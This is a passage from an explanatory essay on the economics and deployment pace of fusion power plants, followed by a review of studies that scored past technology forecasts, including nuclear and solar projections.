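At an 8% learning rate, the cost would fall to the published tenth-plant average of $6,086 at about the 420th plant, roughly the number of fission reactors now running in the world. At 2%, the world could not build enough plants to reach that cost.

Tang told the Institution of Engineering and Technology that the study was the first to give an "evidence-backed range" for fusion (IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*). The evidence is indirect because few technologies are as large and complex as a fusion plant. The closest comparison, fission, became more expensive in most countries as builders gained experience, so even 2% is not a safe lower limit.

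Egemen Kolemen, a plasma physicist at Princeton, thinks the study may be too pessimistic. According to the blog Live in the Future, he told MIT Technology Review that many analysts made the same mistake about solar power before mass production in China brought prices down. Solar panels are a poor comparison because they are small, simple and identical, and Tang's method would have predicted fast learning for them. Kolemen's better objection is that nobody can know the learning rate before anyone has built a plant. The interviews could cover only existing designs, and Tang and colleagues themselves urge researchers to look for designs whose costs could fall faster.

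The MIT study uses a different method and also supports a learning rate near the top of Tang's range. Armstrong and colleagues warn against applying a learning rate to a whole fusion plant, because the turbines, generators and other ordinary equipment are already mature. In their low estimate for a magnetic plant, the reactor equipment makes up about 47% of the construction cost. If that part became 20% cheaper with each doubling of the number of plants built and the rest stayed the same, the tenth plant would cost $9,500 per kilowatt, the same as if the whole plant became 8% cheaper with each doubling. Engineering and management costs might fall too, but the ordinary equipment would limit the total reduction.

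Armstrong and colleagues cite an estimate that the main components of the original ARC reactor design would cost about $1,000 per kilogram to make, roughly 20 times the price of the raw materials. They calculate that a 20% learning rate would bring the cost down to $150 per kilogram, a normal price for heavy forging and welding, by about the 300th plant. At an 8% learning rate, reaching that price would take about seven million plants.

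### The price fusion has to beat

Bob Mumgaard, the chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, has argued that fusion must deliver power at around $50 per MWh for broad adoption, according to Power Magazine. If operation, maintenance and fuel cost $30 per MWh, as in the Berlin data, $20 is left to pay for the plant. On the same assumptions as in the table above, that would cover a construction cost of about $1,300 per kilowatt, close to the price of a gas plant. With operating costs of $20 per MWh, a capacity factor of 90%, financing at 5% and a 40-year life, the $50 price would cover a construction cost of $3,500 per kilowatt, which is still less than a third of the average first-plant estimate.

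Other power sources are also getting cheaper. Live in the Future cites a 2026 estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that power from a new solar farm costs $39 per MWh. Solar farms without storage can't supply power at night, so fusion power could sell for somewhat more. Data-centre owners have been willing to pay $110 to $115 per MWh for steady clean power, according to *The Economics of Fusion Energy* (2026), a student paper at Duke University.

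The same paper is much more optimistic about costs. In its simulation, the typical cost falls from $313 per MWh for a first plant to $45 for a mature one. If the whole drop came from learning, and costs fell 20% each time the total number of plants built doubled, it would take about 400 plants. If costs fell only 8% with each doubling, it would take about ten million. Better reliability could account for some of the drop, since early plants may stand idle much of the time.

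Fusion researchers have begun to treat profitability as a design requirement. *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (Whyte, 2026) sets out a framework built around an "economic Q", by analogy with scientific gain. A plant's economic Q must exceed one for it to make a net return, and the framework applies to plants of any size, according to Physics World's *Researchers propose economic Q metric for judging fusion power plant viability* (2026). Dividing the selling price of electricity by its levelized cost gives a rough idea of how far a plant is from breaking even. If a tenth plant cost $9,500 per kilowatt, its power would cost about $225 per MWh in today's money. Selling that power to a data centre at $115 per MWh would give a ratio of about 0.5.

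### From a first plant to 1% of the world's energy

In 2009 Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, then at the oil company Shell, compared how quickly earlier energy sources had spread. New sources tended to grow about tenfold per decade until they supplied around 1% of the world's energy, a point Kramer and Haigh called "materiality". After that, roughly the same amount of capacity was added each year.

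Lopes Cardozo (2019), in *Economic aspects of the deployment of fusion energy*, applies this pattern to fusion. He measures a source by the average power it delivers over a year, so a plant that runs half the time counts for half its capacity. On this measure, 1% of world energy demand will be roughly 300 GW by mid-century, almost exactly what the world's fission reactors deliver today. ARC, a 400 MW plant with a capacity factor of 75%, would deliver 0.3 GW. To reach 300 GW from a first plant of that size, fusion would have to grow a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings.

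Lopes Cardozo's main case follows the European programme, with three demonstration plants running by 2060. He expects each to run only about 30% of the time, so together they would deliver about 1 GW. That output would have to double a little over eight times to reach 300 GW.

| Doubling time | One ARC-sized plant in 2033 | Three demonstration plants in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years, as for wind and solar | 2058 | 2081 |
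| 3 years, the usual historical pace | 2063 | 2085 |
| 6 years, Lopes Cardozo's realistic case | 2093 | 2109 |

These dates assume that all technical problems are solved and that customers will buy as many plants as the industry can make. The doubling time matters more than the starting date. Lengthening it from 2.5 to six years adds 35 years in the first column, while the two starting dates are only 27 years apart.

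World fission capacity doubled every 2.7 years between 1965 and 1975, which shows that large plants can spread quickly. In an earlier model with Kramer and Guido Lange, Lopes Cardozo assumed that fusion could grow about as fast. By 2019 he thought this unlikely because plants take so long to build. If construction and licensing take ten years and capacity doubles every 2.5 years, each generation must have 16 times as many plants as the last. Investors would, for example, have to order 160 plants based on ten that had only just started operating. If they would only triple the number each time, capacity would double about every six years.

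Utilities in the 1960s avoided the wait by ordering large reactors before any had run. Fusion companies could do the same, but they would run the same risk of building a fault in the first design into every plant under construction. Lopes Cardozo adds that fast growth would commit the industry to one technology early. If the demonstration plants were tokamaks, for example, the industry could not switch to stellarators without slowing down.

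The early plants would also be a poor investment. He estimates that a first commercial generation of ten plants would cost hundreds of billions of euros, perform badly and deliver about as much power as the world's wind turbines did in 2000. He may be somewhat too pessimistic, because ten plants of 1,500 MW would cost about $160 billion before interest, assuming the average first-plant cost in the Berlin data and a learning rate of 8%, though that is still a lot to spend on plants that could not compete.

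Growth slows after 1% because investors have reason not to build factories that will later be unnecessary. Suppose the world eventually has 5,000 fusion plants, each lasting 50 years. Once they are all running, 100 need replacing each year. An industry able to build 250 a year would then have to close more than half its factories, so investors have reason to stop expanding capacity at about 100 plants a year. Building 5,000 plants at that rate takes 50 years.

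Lopes Cardozo uses these numbers to criticize a 2012 projection in which fusion grew from almost nothing in 2080 to between 4,000 and 5,000 GW in 2100. This would require completing about 250 plants of 1,000 MW a year, while the fission industry can build about ten a year. If each plant took ten years to build, investors would have to pay for 2,500 plants before the first one ran.

### Lighter rules, no meltdowns and smaller machines

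One reason supporters of fusion expect it to do better than fission is lighter regulation. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the lighter American rules adopted in 2023 could cut the cost of fusion equipment and buildings by half or more. Their low estimate of a plant's cost assumes the engineering and management costs of a mature gas plant, while their high estimate uses those of a well-run American fission project from before the Three Mile Island accident.

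That comparison probably overstates the effect of regulation. For magnetic fusion plants, the high estimate of equipment and building costs is 2.5 times the low one, but Armstrong and colleagues attribute the gap partly to uncertainty about the cost of making magnets. Fission also became more expensive in France, where the regulator was much less intrusive. Lighter rules would remove one important cause of cost overruns, but poor planning, unfinished designs and inexperienced crews would remain.

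The rules could also become stricter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission based them on machines that hold less than 100 grams of tritium, with no more than 0.1 gram in the vacuum chamber. ARC would burn about 150 grams a day. The commission's independent safety advisers have recommended revisiting the rules when companies propose plants with commercial-scale hazards.

*Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid*, from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, notes that a fission-style meltdown is impossible in a fusion plant. Some parts of the plant will still become radioactive and need storage for decades. The safety advantage may save only a modest amount on construction, since the containment building is a small part of a fission plant's cost. The larger benefit could be public acceptance, which would let companies build closer to towns and sell heat as well as electricity. In the low-cost case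 of the European model in *Is Fusion Too Late?* (Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025), selling heat raises fusion capacity in 2100 from about 800 GW to more than 1,400 GW. That increase depends on local people accepting a plant that contains tritium, and nobody has tested whether they will on a commercial scale.

The case for smaller machines is strong when they are compared with ITER. SPARC should produce 140 MW of fusion power in a plasma one-fortieth the volume of ITER's, or about 7 MW per cubic metre. In *On the size of tokamak fusion power plants*, Zohm (2019) agrees that stronger magnets lead to more compact tokamaks and might make waste heat easier to remove. But he concludes that an attractive plant running continuously would need considerably better plasma performance than experiments have achieved.

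Fusion machines are still large compared with fission reactors. The core of a pressurized-water reactor produces about 100 MW per cubic metre, some 15 times as much as SPARC's plasma, and it does not need magnets around it. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power* argues that a fusion reactor will therefore always be larger and more expensive than a fission reactor of the same output. The association represents the fission industry, and size alone does not prove its claim about cost, but the difference in power density is undisputed. *The Spherical Tokamak for Energy Production*, an introduction to research on Britain's planned STEP plant, says that a fusion plant must probably also be above a minimum size to be commercially viable. At 400 MW, ARC is larger than the small fission reactors planned in Ontario.

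Building smaller plants would lower costs only modestly through learning. An industry needs 100 plants of 1,000 MW to reach 100 GW, or 250 plants of 400 MW. The extra plants amount to 1.3 more doublings, which lowers the cost by about 10% at an 8% learning rate. Small plants could easily lose that advantage if they cost more per kilowatt at the start. Faster construction is a better argument for them. If a plant took four years to build instead of ten, the industry could double every 2.5 years by building three times as many plants in each generation as in the one before, instead of 16 times as many.

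### Models that give fusion a large share

In several models, fusion supplies a large part of the world's electricity by 2100. Spitzer and colleagues reviewed two decades of such models and found shares from 0.1% to 80%, depending mainly on the cost of the plants, the starting date and how many plants the modellers allow each year. In one model, fusion reached 80% with no limit on construction and about 20% when the world could add no more than 100 GW a year. That limit is more than five times the rate fission achieved in its best decade.

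The MIT study calculates how fusion would spread in a world that limits warming to 1.5 °C. The table gives costs for American plants in 2021 dollars.

| Cost in 2035 ($/kW) | Cost in 2050 ($/kW) | Share of world electricity, 2075 | Share, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2,800 | 30% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 5,600 | 22% | 38% |
| About 11,000 | 8,000 | 15% | 27% |
| 16,000 | 11,300 | 4% | 10% |

The Berlin average for a first plant is about $13,600 in 2021 dollars, between the two most expensive cases. At a learning rate of 8%, the cost would fall to $8,000 after about 80 plants, so the MIT team's main case is not extreme on cost.

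The forecast is more optimistic about speed. In it, annual fusion output grows from 2 TWh in 2035 to 375 TWh in 2050, about what French reactors produce in a year. Output would have to double every two years for 15 years, while Lopes Cardozo considers 2.5 years about the shortest doubling time achievable. By 2100 the world would have some 3,400 GW of fusion capacity, which requires adding an average of 66 GW a year for half a century, more than three times fission's pace in the 1980s.

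The result also depends on the model's assumptions about competing power sources. Fission plants initially cost $7,030 per kilowatt, well below fusion's initial price, but Armstrong and colleagues assume that public opposition and regulation keep fission output nearly flat in the United States and Europe, while placing no such limit on fusion. They also add a charge to wind and solar power that rises with their share of supply, reaching $97 per MWh for solar at 45%. Some charge is reasonable because a grid with a lot of solar power needs storage and backup, but cheaper batteries would reduce it.

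Spitzer and colleagues modelled the European system in more detail and found that fusion's share was extremely sensitive to cost. Raising the construction cost by 22.5% reduced fusion's share of generating capacity in 2100 from 43% to 11%, and at the highest cost they modelled, the share was below 1%. Fusion could make a notable contribution if plants cost less than about $4,000 per kilowatt. Introducing fusion in 2050 instead of 2035 changed its final share fairly little but removed most of the financial benefit, because the savings came so late.

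They also tried to infer how likely investors think fusion is to succeed. If fusion starts in 2035 at their middle cost, it saves Europe €253 billion by 2100, discounted to 2030, and they put the investment needed by 2035 at €42 billion. Dividing the investment by the saving implies a 17% chance of success. This is a weak measure of what investors believe, because they receive a company's profits, not the savings of the whole energy system. For a 2050 start, the same method gives close to 100% because the savings are so small. Sophia Spitzer, the lead author, is affiliated with the German company Marvel Fusion, which is developing laser fusion.

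In the middle case, fusion makes electricity more expensive to generate, but the whole system costs about 3% less because it needs fewer batteries and power lines. On these terms, fusion would be useful in a clean grid but would not provide the very cheap power that might create new industries.

Armstrong and colleagues estimate that fusion would add $3.6 trillion to world output between 2035 and 2100, discounted at 6% a year, if plants cost $8,000 per kilowatt in 2050. Without discounting, the gain is about 20 times larger, at some $72 trillion, or an average of $1.1 trillion a year. World income is already more than $100 trillion a year, so that average is about 1% of today's income and would be a smaller share as the world grows richer.

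## How forecasts of other technologies have fared

Most long-range technology forecasts turn out wrong, as those for nuclear power did. In one of the largest attempts to score such forecasts, only about a third came true near the predicted date. The reactor forecasts of the 1970s were too high by an unusually large margin, but later official forecasts of solar power were too low by about as much.

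### Studies that scored old forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as correct if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized".

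About 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave high marks to the business use of computers and to satellite broadcasts received at home. They rated human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining (the idea behind Project Plowshare) among the worst. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright's explanation was that computing was already becoming cheaper and more capable in 1967, and that low costs sustained the trend by letting more people contribute improvements. The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, similarly judged that anyone extending the trends of 1966 would have overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

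Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean that they expected nearly all of the innovations to arrive, which would make them hugely overconfident. Kahn and Wiener also published a separate list of "less likely" innovations, with odds of up to five to one in favour, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that.

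In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored 300 forecasts against a stricter standard, under which the event had to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the nine characteristics they examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

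Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, then applied the same rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), her team took forecasts from 16 well-known reports, including *The Year 2000*, and was able to check 435 of them. Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported the most favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020 and asked ten Army experts whether a tested, working system existed anywhere in the world.

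| Study | Forecasts | Test | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, 1967 for 2000 | Average rating by eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300, technology only | Date within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, all at least 10 years ahead | Date within 30% of the forecast period | 35% overall; technology 37%, energy 31% |
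| Kott and Perconti | 81, military, 1990s for 2020 | A working system exists, with partial credit | 76% |

Kott and Perconti found the same divide as Albright. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing scored 87%, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 65%. Even among weapons, the forecasts that scored better were largely about guided missiles and munitions, which depend on electronics.

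Fye found that 14% of long-range technology forecasts were correct, while Mullins found 37% using the same scoring rule, so the choice of documents evidently matters a great deal. Mullins also found that extrapolating measured trends (48% correct) worked much better than asking experts (16%), but this evidence is weaker because all 61 expert forecasts came from a single report published in 1964.

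### How the scoring changes the score

Vague wording is the most obvious problem. The programmer Dan Luu checked a list of predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that a supporter had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy, and scored it at 7%. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 as an example that nobody can score, because it doesn't say what such a machine would have to do. A 1967 forecast is easier to check. It said that capacity in the European Economic Community, evidently nuclear, would grow a hundredfold to 370,000 MW by 2000, but even the enlarged European Union had only about a third of that.

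Studies that drop the vague forecasts may instead be left with an unrepresentative sample. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts too imprecise to judge and removed the forecasters' caveats from the rest, so "Possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". Their list includes both a prediction that combat aircraft would carry powerful lasers and a prediction that they would not, one of which had to be correct.

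People also remember forecasts selectively. Muehlhauser complains that writers who think long-range forecasting is possible list a few prescient examples, while writers who think it is hopeless list a few disasters. In nuclear power, "too cheap to meter" is famous, but few people have heard of Mayer's estimate of $10 per MWh or Tybout's doubts about capacity factors. Anyone who judged the forecasts of the 1950s by the most famous one would wrongly conclude that nobody had calculated the costs. None of the scoring studies can fully correct for this selective memory, and none counts the important technologies that forecasters failed to predict, an omission that Kott and Perconti acknowledge.

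A high score may also mean only that the questions were easy. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, largely because Caplan makes cautious predictions and bets against people who have made rash ones. Mullins tried to allow for difficulty by calculating how often random guesses would be right, and got 21%. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does not find that comparison convincing. The 21% figure depends on an assumption about which dates a guesser would choose.

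The 30% rule favours distant forecasts. A prediction made in 1970 for 1980 counted as correct if it came true between 1977 and 1983, while one made in 1970 for 2000 could come true from 1991 to 2009. This may be why Mullins found forecasts of more than 20 years no less accurate than ten-year forecasts.

Mullins also concluded that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. That result covers only the 236 events that had happened, since only those had a date to compare. Another 187 had not happened, and leaving them out removes the most overoptimistic forecasts. The same method would not count the predictions of commercial fusion for the 1970s and 1990s as too early, because commercial fusion has not yet arrived.

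### Forecasts of energy demand

In *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002), Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey reviewed long-range forecasts of American energy use. Nearly all the 1970s forecasts for 2000 were far too high. The country used about 76 quadrillion British thermal units (quads) in 1973, after two decades of growth at roughly 3.5% a year. At that pace it would have used about 190 quads in 2000, but it used 99.

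The forecasters had not expected Americans to use energy so much more efficiently in response to the oil shocks. Craig and his colleagues thought forecasters were, more generally, too sure of themselves and left too little room for surprises. Reactor forecasts had the same error because they relied on these energy forecasts.

One forecast of total energy use came close. In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins described a "soft path" on which the United States would need about 95 quads in 2000, though he presented this path as possible, not as the most likely outcome. Small-scale renewable sources would supply about a third of that energy. In fact, all renewables together supplied only about 6% in 2000, mostly from large dams and wood.

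Forecasts of energy demand have also been too low. In 1995 the US Energy Information Administration projected that the world would use 472 quads in 2010, and in 2004 it projected 471. The world used more than 500, mainly because China grew faster than expected. The trade journal Nuclear Engineering International had cited the agreement between the two projections as evidence that demand is fairly easy to predict (NEI, 2004).

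### Solar power, the opposite case

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments and is separate from the atomic agency, publishes the best-known energy projections. In 2010 its main scenario projected that world solar capacity would reach 180 GW in 2024. Capacity passed that figure in early 2015, as Matthieu Metayer, Christian Breyer and Hans-Josef Fell pointed out later that year. By the end of 2024 it was more than 2,000 GW, at least 11 times the projection. The atomic agency's 1975 forecast for nuclear capacity in 2000 was ten times too high, but it covered 25 years, while the solar projection covered only 14.

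The IEA says its main scenario shows the result of existing and announced policies and is not a prediction. That is a fair defence of one edition, but a weaker one of a series whose figures were too low year after year. Carbon Brief reported that, as late as 2021, the agency raised its growth forecast for wind and solar power by another 25%.

Cost forecasts were also too cautious. Rupert Way and colleagues, in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 cost about $20 in 2020, compared with $77 if costs had fallen 2.6% a year and $54 if they had fallen 6%.

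Extrapolating the past would have worked much better. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) forecast that solar modules, the panels themselves, would probably keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, with a wide margin for error. Modules cost roughly $0.80 per watt in 2013. At that rate, they would cost about $0.30 in 2023, in 2020 prices. The actual figure was $0.26, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer's *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026). They say that a few people extrapolated the trend early on but received little attention.

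Jing Meng and colleagues tested this more systematically in 2021, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. For six energy technologies, they compared experts' past estimates of 2019 costs with forecasts that simple models would have produced from the data available at the time. One model assumed that costs fall at a steady rate each year, and the other assumed a constant learning rate. The models' central estimates were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often. But the experts and the models both underestimated progress in almost every case.

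Meng and colleagues also forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies, including nuclear power. The models' cost forecasts were lower than the experts' for products made up of many small units and higher for large plants. Experts seem to expect moderate improvement in everything, so they underestimate progress in solar panels and overestimate it in reactors.

### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

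The most obvious difference between solar panels and reactors is the number built. In 2024 the world installed about 600 GW of solar power, or more than a billion panels, and connected fewer than ten reactors to the grid. A panel maker can change the product and see the results within months, while a reactor builder may wait ten years, by which time many of the engineers have moved on.

The number of units built also affects how quickly forecasters discover their mistakes. New solar prices appear constantly, so errors in solar forecasts soon become clear, while it took years to discover those in forecasts for the reactors of the 1960s boom.

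Customization also affects how fast costs fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind and solar projects in more than 60 countries into the main equipment and everything else, such as foundations, wiring, permits and installation. Since 1990, solar modules have become about 12% cheaper each year, which halves their cost every five and a half years. Wind turbines have become only 4% cheaper each year, and the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen.

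Turbines make up about half the cost of a wind farm. If only the turbines become 4% cheaper each year, the farm costs 35% less after 30 years. If all its costs fell at that rate, it would cost 71% less. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to level off at about $35 per MWh, while solar power falls to about $8 by 2050, or $12 to $15 if installation slows. These figures leave out storage for nights and calm days. The same problem was more severe for American reactors because their engineering and site costs rose.

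The final difference is whether anyone had measured a cost trend when the forecast was made. By 2010 solar modules had a price record more than 30 years long. Fission forecasters in the 1960s had a few small demonstration reactors and the subsidized price of Oyster Creek. They assumed that costs would fall but had no data yet showing a decline. Fusion has no such record either, so Tang and colleagues had to estimate its learning rate indirectly.

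### Cases that do not fit

Some official forecasts of nuclear power were too low. Throughout the 1990s, the Energy Information Administration underestimated world nuclear capacity in 2000, mainly because it was too pessimistic about the United States. Its projections for 2020 then rose in nearly every edition, from about 303 GW in the 2000 edition to 411 GW in the 2005 edition, according to NEI (2005). Actual capacity in 2020 was 392 GW, so the 2000 edition was 23% too low and the 2005 edition was 5% too high.

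The agency had expected old reactors to close when their licences ran out, but their owners extended the licences and learned to run the plants much better. The average American capacity factor rose from under 60% in 1980 to nearly 90% in 2000. Reactors are still large and complex, but running one means doing the same jobs year after year, and operators can copy each other across hundreds of similar plants. Repetition may therefore matter more than the size of the machine. Solar installation supports this. Installers work on site and need local permits, but they do very similar jobs thousands of times, and the cost of installation has fallen about as fast as the cost of the modules.

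Forecasts based on measured trends can also be wrong. Kurzweil relied on such trends more than almost anyone, and Luu shows how this misled him. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. The American figure was about 0.2 years. He also expected computer performance to improve ever faster, although chip engineers already knew that some of the methods behind past gains were close to their limits.

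The nuclear forecasters of 1975 also had data on past trends, in reactor capacity and electricity demand. But those trends could continue only while reactors stayed affordable and customers wanted the power. A long fall in cost is better evidence because a cheaper product tends to attract more buyers, which leads to more production and still lower costs.

Even so, the case for extrapolating costs is probably weaker than it looks. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that researchers have tested the two simple models on about 60 technologies. A technology usually needs years of sales to leave a usable cost record, so products that failed early are likely to be missing from the tests. The tests are therefore much better evidence of how costs behave in an established industry than of whether a new machine will ever lead to one.

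### Being right about one thing and wrong about the next

Forecasts score lower on harder questions. Kott and Perconti judged forecasts only by whether a working system existed, and 76% were correct. Mullins also required the date to be roughly right, and 37% of the technology forecasts she assessed were correct. Of the 91 forecasts she assessed about the economy, 17 were correct, no better than her estimate for random guessing. The forecasts came from different sources, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with Fye's finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when.

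A technology can also work and still go unused, as happened with nuclear excavation. Kay's example is the automated shop, which was technically feasible in 1998 but unwanted. Amazon began opening shops without cashiers in 2018 and later closed many of them.

Solar power became cheap far sooner than the official forecasts implied, but its effect on national income is still small. It supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024. If generating electricity costs 1% of national income, as it did in the United States in the 1950s, and solar power costs half as much as the alternative, that 7% saves less than 0.04% of income. If solar power supplied half of all electricity at the same relative cost, it would save 0.25%.
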